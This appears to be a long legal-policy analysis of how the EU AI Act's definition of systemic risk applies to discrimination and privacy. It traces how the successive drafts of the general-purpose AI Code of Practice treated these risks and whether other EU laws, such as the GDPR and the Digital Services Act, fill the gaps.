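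Paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's guidelines are the best official evidence that general abilities do not count as high-impact capabilities. Under these paragraphs, a provider can contest its model's classification by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using benchmark results, the number of parameters, details of the training data and similar information. If the provider succeeds, the Commission will accept that the model presents no systemic risks, because such risks are specific to high-impact capabilities. This procedure would make no sense if every ability to generate text counted as a high-impact capability, because all language models can generate text and no benchmark result could show otherwise. Hacker and colleagues are therefore right to cite these paragraphs against the shared-capability reading.

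But the paragraphs don't settle which risks the provider of a classified model must assess. They establish that a model without high-impact capabilities has no systemic risks. This doesn't imply that when a model has such capabilities, only the risks they increase are systemic. That conclusion would have to rest on the wording of Article 3(65) itself, and the Commission had no reason to draw it in the guidelines on contesting a classification.

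The legislators supported the narrow reading more directly in Recital 111, where they wrote that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Someone who thinks bias comes mainly from training data, and has little to do with capability, can fairly cite that sentence.

The chairs, the independent experts appointed by the Commission to write the code, also favoured a narrow scope. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the statement that they and their vice-chairs published with the final code in July 2025. They said the core component of the definition was that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that they had drafted the chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They feared that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Among other remedies, they asked the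 Commission to publish enforcement priorities that would apply the duties only to risks specific to "the frontier of capabilities".

The chairs knew the code better than anyone, so their view deserves attention, but they were asking the Commission to state its interpretation clearly, which suggests that it had not already done so. They also used one clause to limit both the number of companies with duties and the range of risks those companies must assess. Their concern about hundreds of models is a good reason to limit the number of companies but not the range of risks, because the 5 to 15 largest developers can presumably afford to test for bias as well as for help with weapons.

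The weakest premise is the empirical one, that weaker models are about as harmful to rights. It may be true of some harms and false of others. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models better understood African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use, but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This result doesn't show that discrimination in general increases with capability, but it does show that nobody can exclude discrimination as a category without measuring it. On the level reading, a provider has to make the comparison for each kind of harm, and the answer may change from one model to the next.

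### Classifying a model and assessing its risks

The best-known objection to the narrow reading came from people who had negotiated the Act. In March 2025, after the third draft of the code had made the assessment of many rights risks optional, eight of them wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy. They included Brando Benifei, who had co-led the negotiations for Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led them for the Spanish presidency of the Council. All except Artigas were current or former members of Parliament, and they came from four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens.

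The signatories argued that the draft confused the test for classifying a model with the risks its provider must then assess. On their reading of the Act, a model first qualifies because of its capabilities, or because the Commission designates it for its size, impact and reach. The provider must then assess any systemic risks the model may pose, including those to fundamental rights. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform qualifies because of its number of users and must then assess all the listed risks. In their view, the risks of a qualifying model are inherently significant and need no further narrowing by severity or significance.

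The signatories were right that classification and assessment are separate steps, with Article 51 governing the first and Article 55 the second. But the specificity requirement is in Article 3(65), which defines what a provider has to assess under Article 55, and not in the Article 51 classification test. A provider therefore cannot ignore that part of the definition once its model has qualified. The signatories quoted the definition's list of protected interests without explaining the purpose of its words about high-impact capabilities. The comparison with the Digital Services Act doesn't support their argument, because that law contains no such words.

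The signatories also wrote that making rights risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". This is useful evidence, particularly because Artigas had represented the Council, which had shown less interest than Parliament in adding rights to the rules on models. Still, what negotiators write after a law is adopted cannot change its text, and the specificity requirement was in the drafts before fundamental rights were. The negotiators may well have agreed to include rights without noticing how much the earlier clause would restrict them.

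Their constitutional argument is stronger. They cited Court of Justice case law under which the EU legislature must set the essential rules on a subject itself and may not delegate them. A voluntary code therefore cannot narrow the Act. By the same logic, it cannot widen the Act by dropping the specificity requirement, so the argument does not prove that providers must assess every risk to fundamental rights. It does rule out an interpretation under which no such risk could ever qualify, because the legislature expressly named fundamental rights in the definition.

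The word "possible" in Article 55 gives the letter some further support, although the signatories did not mention it. As the Future of Life Institute reproduces the article, providers must assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks. A provider cannot know whether discrimination is markedly worse in its model than in weaker ones until it has tested for it. If the risk turns out to be no higher, Article 55 does not require the provider to mitigate it, but the provider should still have tested for it. On this interpretation, a provider should assess a risk before using the specificity requirement to rule it out. The negotiators wanted more than this, but it fits the text better than their position or a blanket exclusion of rights.

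### Whether reach can replace capability

CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, objected to the narrow reading on different grounds in the same month. It described the third draft as requiring a risk to be caused by high-impact capabilities. Passing the classification threshold would not be enough, and a provider would also have to establish that each risk came from whatever made its model more sophisticated than others. CDT argued that the scale of a model's effects should count instead, because the most capable models are likely to be the basis for many different applications and so can greatly amplify existing risks.

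This goes too far as an interpretation of Article 3(65) alone. The definition mentions reach as one of the ways a risk can have a significant impact on the market. The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities comes before that clause and applies to the whole sentence. Wide use can make a risk significant, but it cannot by itself meet this requirement. Under Recital 110, on which CDT also relies, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach.

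Other parts of the Act, however, support CDT's argument more strongly than CDT claimed. Under Article 51, as the European Commission reproduces it, an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models can be enough for designation, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of business users and end users. Recital 111 also includes a significant impact on the internal market due to a model's reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. So it seems the Commission could designate a model with ordinary capabilities because a very large number of people and companies depend on it.

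This creates a problem for the narrow reading. If every systemic risk had to be specific to capabilities that such a model lacks, its provider would have no systemic risks to assess, and designation would add at most some reporting and cybersecurity duties. The guidelines have the same problem. Under paragraph 37, a model without high-impact capabilities does not present systemic risks. Yet in paragraph 42 the Commission reserves the right to designate a model even after accepting the provider's arguments, which may include that the model lacks those capabilities. In its questions and answers, the Commission avoids the problem by describing systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact.

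A defender of the narrow reading could reply that Article 3(65) refers to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models as a class. A designated model might then cause the same kind of harm by other means, and its provider would assess that harm. This reply fits the wording only by loosening the link between a risk and the capabilities of the particular model. Accepting that for designated models makes it hard to insist on a strict link for other models.

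CDT's remaining textual arguments are weaker. It pointed out that providers must report serious incidents, which under Article 3(49) include infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. It would be strange to require reports about a kind of harm that nobody had to anticipate. But the legislators wrote that definition for all AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, so it is weak evidence about the risks of models. CDT also cited Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own specifications when technical standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. That power also covers the duties on general-purpose models, which suggests that the legislators expected those duties to protect rights in some way, but it doesn't indicate which rights risks are specific to high-impact capabilities.

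Together, these provisions support counting the people affected when comparing levels of risk. In the example, the new model's 200,000 wrongful rejections would then matter more than its slightly lower error rate. The provider of a model that qualified because of its capabilities should still be able to point to some connection between those capabilities and the model's wide use, but for a model that the Commission designated because of its reach, that reach has to be enough.

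### Two meanings of "Union market"

A rights risk that meets the specificity test must still have a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues consider two interpretations of this requirement. Under the economic interpretation, the market means commercial activity such as trade, employment and lending, and harm to rights counts only if it affects that activity. Under the constitutional interpretation, which they prefer, the market is a space that law has created and closely regulates. Fundamental rights are part of what constitutes it, so serious damage to them is itself an impact on the market.

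For the two risks in the example, the choice makes little difference. A biological attack that killed 10,000 people would disrupt trade and travel. Discrimination in recruitment also has economic effects, because it prevents employers from finding the best person for a job. Hacker and colleagues add that biased credit scores and insurance prices restrict people's access to capital. They conclude that large-scale discrimination would meet even a requirement of measurable economic harm.

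Other serious violations of rights would leave almost no trace in economic statistics. For example, a chatbot might regularly demean members of a religious minority, or reveal to strangers that a private individual has HIV. Even where there is an economic effect, it can be a poor measure of the harm. If a biased model rejects a qualified applicant who soon finds an equally productive job, the economy loses very little, but the applicant has still suffered discrimination.

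The wording slightly favours the constitutional interpretation. The legislators wrote of a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, which suggests that they saw such effects as a normal cause of market impact. Hacker and colleagues admit that this isn't conclusive, because the text, read literally, still requires a market impact as well as the negative effect. They also rely on the Act's purpose, which includes protecting rights, and on its scope, which extends well beyond commerce to areas such as the use of AI in law enforcement.

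The economic interpretation relies on the Act's legal basis, the EU's power over the internal market. But the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis, and its provisions on systemic risk contain no market condition. The drafting history doesn't support a strict economic test either. The phrase came from the business-user test, which measured how widely companies used a model and didn't require proof that the model had caused them a loss.

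If harm to rights itself counts as an impact on the market, the market condition adds little for the listed interests beyond requiring that the impact be "significant". Hacker and colleagues would accept that, and they propose deleting the condition. Until that happens, they want the Commission to issue guidelines, or the legislators to add a recital, to clarify that the impact need not be purely economic.

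## How the drafts of the code moved discrimination and privacy between lists

The chairs had to turn this definition into lists of risks, which they did four times in eight months. They put discrimination on the compulsory list in the first two drafts and took it off in the third. Privacy was always among the further risks a provider might find, never on the compulsory list. With each text, the chairs changed how seriously signatories had to take these further risks.

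In the table, "compulsory" means that signatories had to treat the risk as systemic whatever they thought of it themselves.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Compulsory, if large-scale and illegal | Compulsory, if large-scale and illegal, but not if someone misuses the model on purpose | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw upon |
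| Privacy | A further risk signatories "may identify" | Signatories commit to considering it | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw upon |
| Sexual images without consent | An open question | Signatories commit to considering it | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw upon |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, together with disinformation | Compulsory, if large-scale | Compulsory | Compulsory |
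| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory, with automated AI research as a separate risk | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |

### Six risks and an open question

The chairs began work in October 2024 and had a first draft by 14 November. Three working groups shared the part on systemic risk. Their chairs were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Measure 6 of *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. These were cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, the automated use of models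 for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and "large-scale discrimination". The chairs defined the last as large-scale illegal discrimination of "individuals, communities, or societies".

The last few words of that definition come from Recital 110, but the word "illegal" does not. The recital refers to "harmful" bias and discrimination.

The chairs put privacy on the optional list, although the recital mentions it too. Signatories "may identify" further systemic risks, considering for example large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance. The chairs gave no reason for this. Recital 110 has a single item on disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights. The chairs' entry on manipulation uses the part about disinformation and the phrase "democratic values and human rights", but leaves out privacy. The chairs probably worked from the recital,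 and if so, they split this item between the compulsory and the optional list.

The chairs mentioned non-consensual sexual images only in a box of open questions, where they asked how the list should address these images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the same box, they asked which criteria decide whether a risk is systemic. The first list therefore came before any published test for inclusion, so the presence of discrimination on it is weak evidence of a legal doctrine.

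The chairs also added a caveat that the absence of a specific measure in the code does not absolve a provider of its responsibility for systemic risks, and they kept it with small changes in the next two drafts. So when they left privacy off the compulsory list, they did not mean to settle whether the Act itself requires providers to deal with it.

### A narrower duty on discrimination and a stronger one on privacy

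The second draft followed on 19 December. In the five weeks between the drafts, the chairs received 354 written submissions and held workshops with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They cut the compulsory list to five entries by moving automated AI research into the entry on loss of human oversight.

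*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) kept discrimination but gave it a much longer entry. It renamed the risk "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and traced it to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies as distinct from its abilities. Its two examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from a model to many products built on it. The second is almost exactly the value chain condition of Article 3(65).

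Two notes then excluded the lawful exercise of free expression or artistic freedom, and intentional misuse, from the entry. A model that marked women down when an employer asked it for the best candidates would count towards the risk, but not one that rejected women because the employer told it to. The chairs did not explain why they excluded intentional misuse. Perhaps they thought that an employer who wants to discriminate can do so without an advanced model, but they did not apply that reasoning to weapons or cyber offence, where misuse is the main concern.

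The digital rights organisation had asked for the opposite in its submission on the first draft, where it wanted both "large-scale" and "illegal" removed (CDT, 2024). It feared that if only large numbers counted, providers would give less priority to discrimination against small minorities, whom the right exists to protect. It also pointed to uncertainty about how anti-discrimination law applies to general-purpose models. Both points are fair, but the first is harder to answer, because a model that treats nearly every member of a very small community unfairly may still affect too few people to qualify. However, the chairs could not have dropped the idea of scale altogether, because the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act requires a significant impact and the possibility of spread "at scale", although it does not require illegality.

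The second draft was a clear improvement for privacy. It committed signatories to considering a list of additional risks, whereas the first draft had left them free to think of some themselves. One entry covered risks to fundamental rights, with privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples. A provider that concluded one of these was a systemic risk of its model also had to define risk tiers for it, including a level it considered unacceptable. A provisional performance indicator set a target of defining tiers for 100% of identified risks.

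The chairs also answered their own question about criteria. They published the considerations they had used to choose the compulsory risks, in three groups:

- the definition in the Act, including specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact, reach and effects on fundamental rights;
- the nature of the harm, such as whether it is fast, cascading or irreversible, or whether a few people can cause a lot of it;
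- practical matters, such as whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model provider can assess it, and whether anyone has already done so.

Discrimination fits the practical considerations well, because the G7 code mentions it and researchers were testing language models for bias long before they tested them for loss of control. It fits speed and irreversibility less well. More importantly, the chairs kept discrimination even though the specificity requirement was on the list of considerations. They did not state that a risk had to satisfy every consideration, so this does not prove that they thought discrimination met the requirement, but it does show that they did not regard the requirement as a reason to exclude it.

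The chairs warned readers not to rely on anything that had stayed the same, since they might not have got to it yet. That warning applies less to the discrimination entry, which they had plainly worked on. Their brief note on the changes said they wanted to mark which risks would be the immediate basis for a provider's work, while leaving "significant flexibility" to identify others. The AI Office added a box suggesting that the lists might ultimately belong in its guidelines, because the concept of systemic risk must mean the same for providers that do not sign the code. The lists nevertheless stayed in the code.

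### Two reasons for removing discrimination

The Commission published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March, after the chairs had counted 336 submissions on the second draft. Appendix 1.1 of its Safety and Security section lists four "selected types of systemic risk": cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination is in Appendix 1.2, headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

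That second appendix has three groups of risks: those to public health, safety and security; those to fundamental rights; and those to society as a whole. The examples for fundamental rights are risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination, and privacy and data protection, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The words "large-scale" and "illegal" no longer appear, and intentional misuse is no longer excluded. CDT got the broad wording it had asked for, but assessing the risk stopped being compulsory at the same time.

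The chairs gave two reasons in their summary of changes. They had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They had also found that some serious risks previously considered for the list were better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or through other laws, such as the EU's data protection and platform laws. They didn't name these risks, but discrimination was the only one they had taken off the list.

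These reasons are hard to reconcile. If discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it is not a systemic risk, and it doesn't matter what other laws do about it. If it is a systemic risk, Article 55 requires providers to assess it, with no exception for risks that another law addresses. The chairs also applied the second reason inconsistently. They kept harmful manipulation on the list even though they defined it largely in the language of the Act's own ban on manipulative AI systems and referred signatories to the Commission's guidelines on that ban.

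The first reason is the more serious, and it may be right for some kinds of discrimination on the level reading of the specificity requirement. But the definition in the Act had not changed since December, and the chairs cited no new evidence about how bias varies with capability. They had instead changed the considerations. They replaced "specific to high-impact capabilities" with "specific to advanced capabilities", which they explained as the capabilities of the most advanced models. They removed the reference to reach and to effects on fundamental rights, leaving only large-scale negative effects. They also deleted the practical considerations, which discrimination had met best, because these might change over time and depend on each signatory's circumstances.

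The new entry on manipulation included the propensity of models to manipulate, and the one on loss of control included propensities related to autonomy and human values. The fact that discrimination comes from a model's tendencies is therefore not enough to explain its removal.

The chairs wrote that many of the risks on the longer list in Appendix 1.2 were important to consider. They wanted to avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set" of risks when so much was uncertain, and to leave room for risks that providers "may choose" to assess in the future. This is a good argument for having an open list beside the compulsory one, but it does not justify moving a risk from the compulsory list to the open one, since the December draft already had both lists and was just as open to additions.

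*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), one of many protests at the draft, described the second list as having gone from "additional" to "optional". That is accurate for the change from December to March, but privacy had been at least as optional in November. "Optional" also simplifies the March text a little, because providers could not skip the appendix, although they could dismiss the risks in it quite easily. As CDT described the rule, providers had to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, but had to select them for further assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities.

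A less visible change weakened the rules for rights risks that did pass this test. Measurable risk tiers, with at least one unacceptable tier, were now mandatory only for the four selected risks. For any other systemic risk, a provider still had to set criteria in advance for what it would accept, but without measurable tiers, its criteria for privacy could be much vaguer than those for weapons. The chairs explained that tiers might not be appropriate for these other risks, "as indicated in stakeholder feedback". This explanation has some merit, because it is hard to say what the second-highest tier of privacy loss would be.

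### Which words changed in the final text

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, kept the same four compulsory risks in July. The changes were in the list around them:

- The heading "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks" became "Types of risks".
- The three groups became five separate types, one for each of the interests in Article 3(65), including fundamental rights.
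- In March these were types of risk "from which systemic risks may arise". In July they became the starting point for identifying systemic risks, with examples that signatories "will draw upon".
- The four "selected types of systemic risk" became "specified systemic risks" and moved from Appendix 1.1 to Appendix 1.4. The five types took their place in Appendix 1.1.

Freedom of expression, non-discrimination, and privacy and data protection are still among the examples. The chairs no longer sorted the examples by type, and they attached child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the example on illegal and otherwise harmful content. In March they had explicitly listed both as risks to fundamental rights.

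Providers could treat the whole list as a suggestion when the text said "potential", but they can't now that it says "will". For privacy and sexual images, this roughly restores the December draft, in which signatories committed to considering them. The coverage of discrimination is stronger than in March but weaker than in December, because a provider can once again consider it and conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model.

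The final text also makes that conclusion easier to draw in one respect. In the March draft, specificity to advanced capabilities was one of six considerations that "inform the selection" of other risks. In July, the chairs divided such considerations into essential and contributing characteristics, and made specificity to high-impact capabilities one of the essential ones. They also restored reach, but only as a contributing characteristic.

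Fundamental rights appear once within the four specified risks, in the entry on harmful manipulation. The chairs had referred there to human rights in November and to fundamental rights in December. In March they replaced this with a definition about models causing individuals to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and they added a mention of people exploited because of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. The July definition returned to influence on large populations or important decision-makers, and it names damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as a possible result. Providers must therefore always assess harm to rights through this kind of manipulation, but the entry does not cover a biased hiring tool that manipulates nobody.

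The chairs annotated the second and third drafts with reasons for each change, but did not do so for the final text. In their accompanying statement, they relied on the specificity requirement and on their assumption that only a few companies would have to follow the chapter. That accounts for the four specified risks. The firmer wording on the five types looks more like a concession to critics of the March draft, who had objected most to the word "optional".

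## Whether other EU laws already cover the rights risks

In March 2025 the chairs justified the shorter compulsory list partly by arguing that other laws deal better with some serious risks. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Overlap with these laws cannot excuse a provider from complying with Article 55. But if they already require someone to find and correct a model's bias, very little was lost in practice when discrimination came off the compulsory list.

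### The case for leaving rights to other laws

The chairs gave this reason in a single sentence, but it can support a stronger argument. Much discrimination happens when a company uses a model, in circumstances the developer usually doesn't know. The developer can only test the model in general, such as by checking how often it assumes that a nurse is a woman. A model that does well on such a test may still discriminate in a particular product, and one that does badly may be harmless when used to translate manuals.

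Existing laws also give victims remedies that the code doesn't, such as the right under the GDPR to complain to an independent authority and claim compensation. The code consists of commitments that companies make to a regulator, and a rejected applicant cannot claim anything under it.

Duplicate duties also burden companies. A company that builds its model into its own search engine may already have to write an impact assessment under the GDPR and an annual risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues report that critics of this overlap fear conflicting or repeated assessments, which could hold back innovation. The chairs' drafting principles ruled out any burden that was excessive in relation to its purpose. Staff who write another report on bias also have less time to test whether the model helps with weapons, which few other laws require.

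The argument that other EU laws already cover the rights risks works only if those laws require roughly the same thing as the AI Act. EU legislators set that standard for overlapping product laws in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit certain AI Act duties where a product law offers equivalent or higher protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

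Letting organisations reuse earlier work also reduces duplication, and it sacrifices less than dropping a duty would. The Omnibus lets organisations refer to their GDPR impact assessment when they write a fundamental rights impact assessment. Similarly, the chairs' third draft let signatories reuse one model's risk analysis for another model derived from it.

### A biased model in a letting agency

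A hypothetical example shows what the laws require. A developer sells access to a systemic-risk model but runs no large platform. A small software company uses the model to build a tool that ranks letters from prospective tenants, and a letting agency uses the tool. The model tends to give lower scores to letters written in a style typical of an ethnic minority, a bias that nobody intended or has noticed.

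According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide, the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, and life and health insurance. Choosing a tenant is not on it. (A tool that judged applicants' ability to pay might count as credit scoring, so suppose that this one considers only how they write.)

The European Commission describes systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories as unregulated. When it prepared the AI Act, it estimated that 85% of systems would be in this group. That estimate predates ChatGPT and counts systems, not the people they affect, so it doesn't show how much discrimination the rules miss. But the letting tool is clearly not unusual in falling outside those categories.

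The tool is almost unregulated. Under the amended Article 4, the software company and the agency must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they needn't guarantee any particular level of it. Neither has to test the tool for bias. The new Article 4a allows them, and the developer, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the legislators added that this permission "does not create any obligation" to do so. They evidently knew of the gap, because they acknowledged in recital 9 that biased tools outside the high-risk list can exclude people from public services.

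### What the high-risk rules would add

If the software company sold the same tool to employers for ranking job applicants, the tool would be a high-risk system under the AI Act. The company would then have to manage risks to fundamental rights under Article 9 and examine its data for bias under Article 10. CDT responded to the chairs a week after the third draft, going through the laws one by one. It argued that even these duties would not cover bias that comes from the model.

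CDT argues that the duty in Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the design of its system or through technical information. It is right that redesigning a recruitment tool doesn't change the model inside it, but it concludes too much from this. The tool's provider could choose another model, rewrite every letter in a neutral style before scoring it, or warn employers about the problem. The provider can often reduce the harm without removing the cause, but every company that builds on the model has to discover the same bias and work around it separately.

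CDT also argued that Article 10 applies to the model's data only if the same company provides both the model and the high-risk system. That seems right for the developer's training data. But a company that further trains a model it bought must examine the data it uses to do so, and Article 10(6) extends the duty to test data even where a system involves no training. A good set of test letters could reveal the bias, but not its cause.

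The software company would need information from the developer, and the law on this has improved since CDT wrote. CDT complained that the third draft required developers to document their measures for detecting bias but not to share that documentation with companies that built on their models. The Omnibus rewrote Article 25(4), which now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. A supplier and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Either can be fined for a breach. The duty exists only for high-risk systems, so it does not help with the tenant tool.

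Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants usually doesn't have to carry one out.

None of these duties applies yet. When the chairs relied on them, the duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were late. Developers of new models will therefore have had duties under Article 55 for 28 months before Articles 9 and 10 apply to the makers of recruitment tools.

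The gap will last longer for some tools. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A biased recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The chairs could not have foreseen the delay, but it has weakened their argument since March 2025.

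### When a model holds personal data

With some exceptions, the GDPR applies to any organisation that handles personal data, however small its model. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses how the GDPR applies to models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure that national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, wrote the opinion at the request of the Irish authority.

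A developer needs a legal basis for training a model on personal data. If it relies on its "legitimate interest", it must identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. It must then show that it needs the data and could not achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way. It must also check that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Developers that rely on this basis therefore already have to carry out a kind of rights assessment, whether or not they have signed the code.

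Whether the finished model is itself subject to the GDPR depends on whether it is anonymous. The EDPB rejects the view that a model never contains personal data because it consists only of numbers. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and someone may be able to get it out. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions, judged by all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

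- the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training data is insignificant;
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

National authorities decide this case by case. A model that a developer has adapted to imitate one person's voice from recordings can never pass.

If a model is anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully. If the model still holds personal data, a company that deploys it should check that the developer trained it lawfully, considering where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement.

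This is substantial protection for privacy, but it has little to do with discrimination. An anonymous model can still give lower scores to letters from members of a minority. The EDPB left the GDPR provisions that matter most for such cases out of its opinion, namely those on sensitive data, automated decisions and data protection impact assessments, though it noted that they may still play an important role.

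Other EU laws cover these risks mainly by regulating the letting agency. The letters contain personal data whether or not the model does, so the agency must process them fairly. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and losing a flat may well qualify. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, the software company might be responsible for its ranking too. If the risk to people's rights is high, the agency must also write an impact assessment that covers other rights as well as privacy, but it would have to do so without being able to examine the model.

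CDT objected that what the GDPR's duties mean in practice for models was still under discussion. The EDPB's list of protective measures is neither complete nor binding, and CDT wanted the code to make those measures standard practice. That would have been useful, although the chairs had no authority to decide what the GDPR requires. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR almost entirely unaffected, so a developer must comply with both laws.

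Of the four laws, the GDPR best supports the chairs' argument, but it does so for privacy. The chairs had removed discrimination from the compulsory list, which had never included privacy.

### Platforms and gatekeepers

The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines above its threshold of 45 million users to assess risks to fundamental rights. As CDT pointed out, a model developer has this duty only if it also runs such a service and uses the model in it. The duty applies to nobody in the letting example.

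The AI Act gives the chairs some support for models inside these large services. Under Recital 118, which Hacker and colleagues quote, the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" because the service already has to manage its risks under the Digital Services Act. The presumption doesn't hold if significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model. Since that act covers fundamental rights and doesn't mention biological weapons, the recital fits the risk of discrimination much better than the weapons risk.

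However, the recital does not support the chairs' general claim, because it concerns only the Digital Services Act and only models inside very large platforms and search engines. If a developer uses a model in its own search engine and also sells the software company access to that model, an assessment of the search engine would not show how the letting tool treats applicants.

The quality of the platforms' assessments is also in doubt. CDT cites an initial analysis of the first published reports, which found that platforms had focused on risks from their users and neglected risks from the design of their services, including algorithms. Hacker and colleagues add that a platform can make a model's faults much worse, because the platform's recommendation algorithms may spread a biased answer to millions of people. They accept the premise of Recital 118 only if companies assess the model and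 the platform together.

The Digital Markets Act is the least relevant of the four laws and would not help the rejected tenants. It promotes fair competition by regulating "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because of their power over important online services. CDT observed that some model developers are not gatekeepers and that the law does not require gatekeepers to assess risks to fundamental rights. CDT's claim that the law contains no rights-specific obligations is slightly too strong, since gatekeepers generally may not combine personal data from different services without consent.

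### The laws that the chairs did not name

The rejected tenants' best protection is in the EU's equality directives, which the chairs did not mention. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits ethnic discrimination in housing available to the public, including unintentional indirect discrimination, so the letting agency could be liable under it. EU equality law covers discrimination based on religion, age, disability or sexual orientation only in employment, so it would not help applicants whom the model disadvantaged on those grounds, though national law may.

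Equality law also depends on someone noticing the discrimination, but an applicant sees one rejection and has no access to the other letters or their scores. Under the directive, the agency must justify itself once the applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts would have to come from the agency's records or from tests that nobody has run. Article 55 would require the developer to look for discrimination before anyone is harmed.

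Liability law has become less helpful in this respect. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have harmonised rules on the burden of proof in claims about AI. In its 2025 work programme, a month before the third draft, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, covers software and AI, but DLA Piper notes that it is limited to certain types of damage. These include injury and property damage, but not unequal treatment as such.

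### Who would have to find the bias

The table sets out the duties in the letting example.

| Law | Model developer | Software company | Letting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | None | None | None |
| AI Act, other rules for this tool | None | Staff's AI literacy | Staff's AI literacy |
| AI Act, rules for models | Documentation, and assessment under Article 55 if the bias may be a systemic risk | None | None |
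| GDPR | Lawful training, and further duties if the model holds personal data | Depends on whether it only follows the agency's instructions | Fair processing, limits on automated decisions and possibly an impact assessment |
| Digital Services Act, systemic risks | None | None | None |
| Digital Markets Act | None | None | None |
| Equality law | Unclear | Unclear | Liability for ethnic discrimination |

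The agency has the most duties but is badly placed to find the cause. It would need to record applicants' ethnicity to see the pattern, and even then it could not tell whether the model caused it. The developer could find out much more easily by giving the model thousands of pairs of letters that differ only in style. If 500 companies build products on the model, one such test takes far less work than 500 separate investigations, so the concern about duplicate work is also a reason to test the model itself.

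CDT concluded that the third draft placed the whole burden of finding and reducing rights risks on the companies that build on a model. This is close to the truth for discrimination but an exaggeration for privacy, where developers have their own duties under the GDPR. The software company has good reason to test for discrimination too, because a developer's test would miss biases that appear only in a particular product, such as one caused by the agency's own instructions to the tool. But that doesn't make the developer's test unnecessary. Article 55 is the only provision in the table that could require the developer's test, and whether it does depends on the specificity requirement.

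### Supervision after the Digital Omnibus

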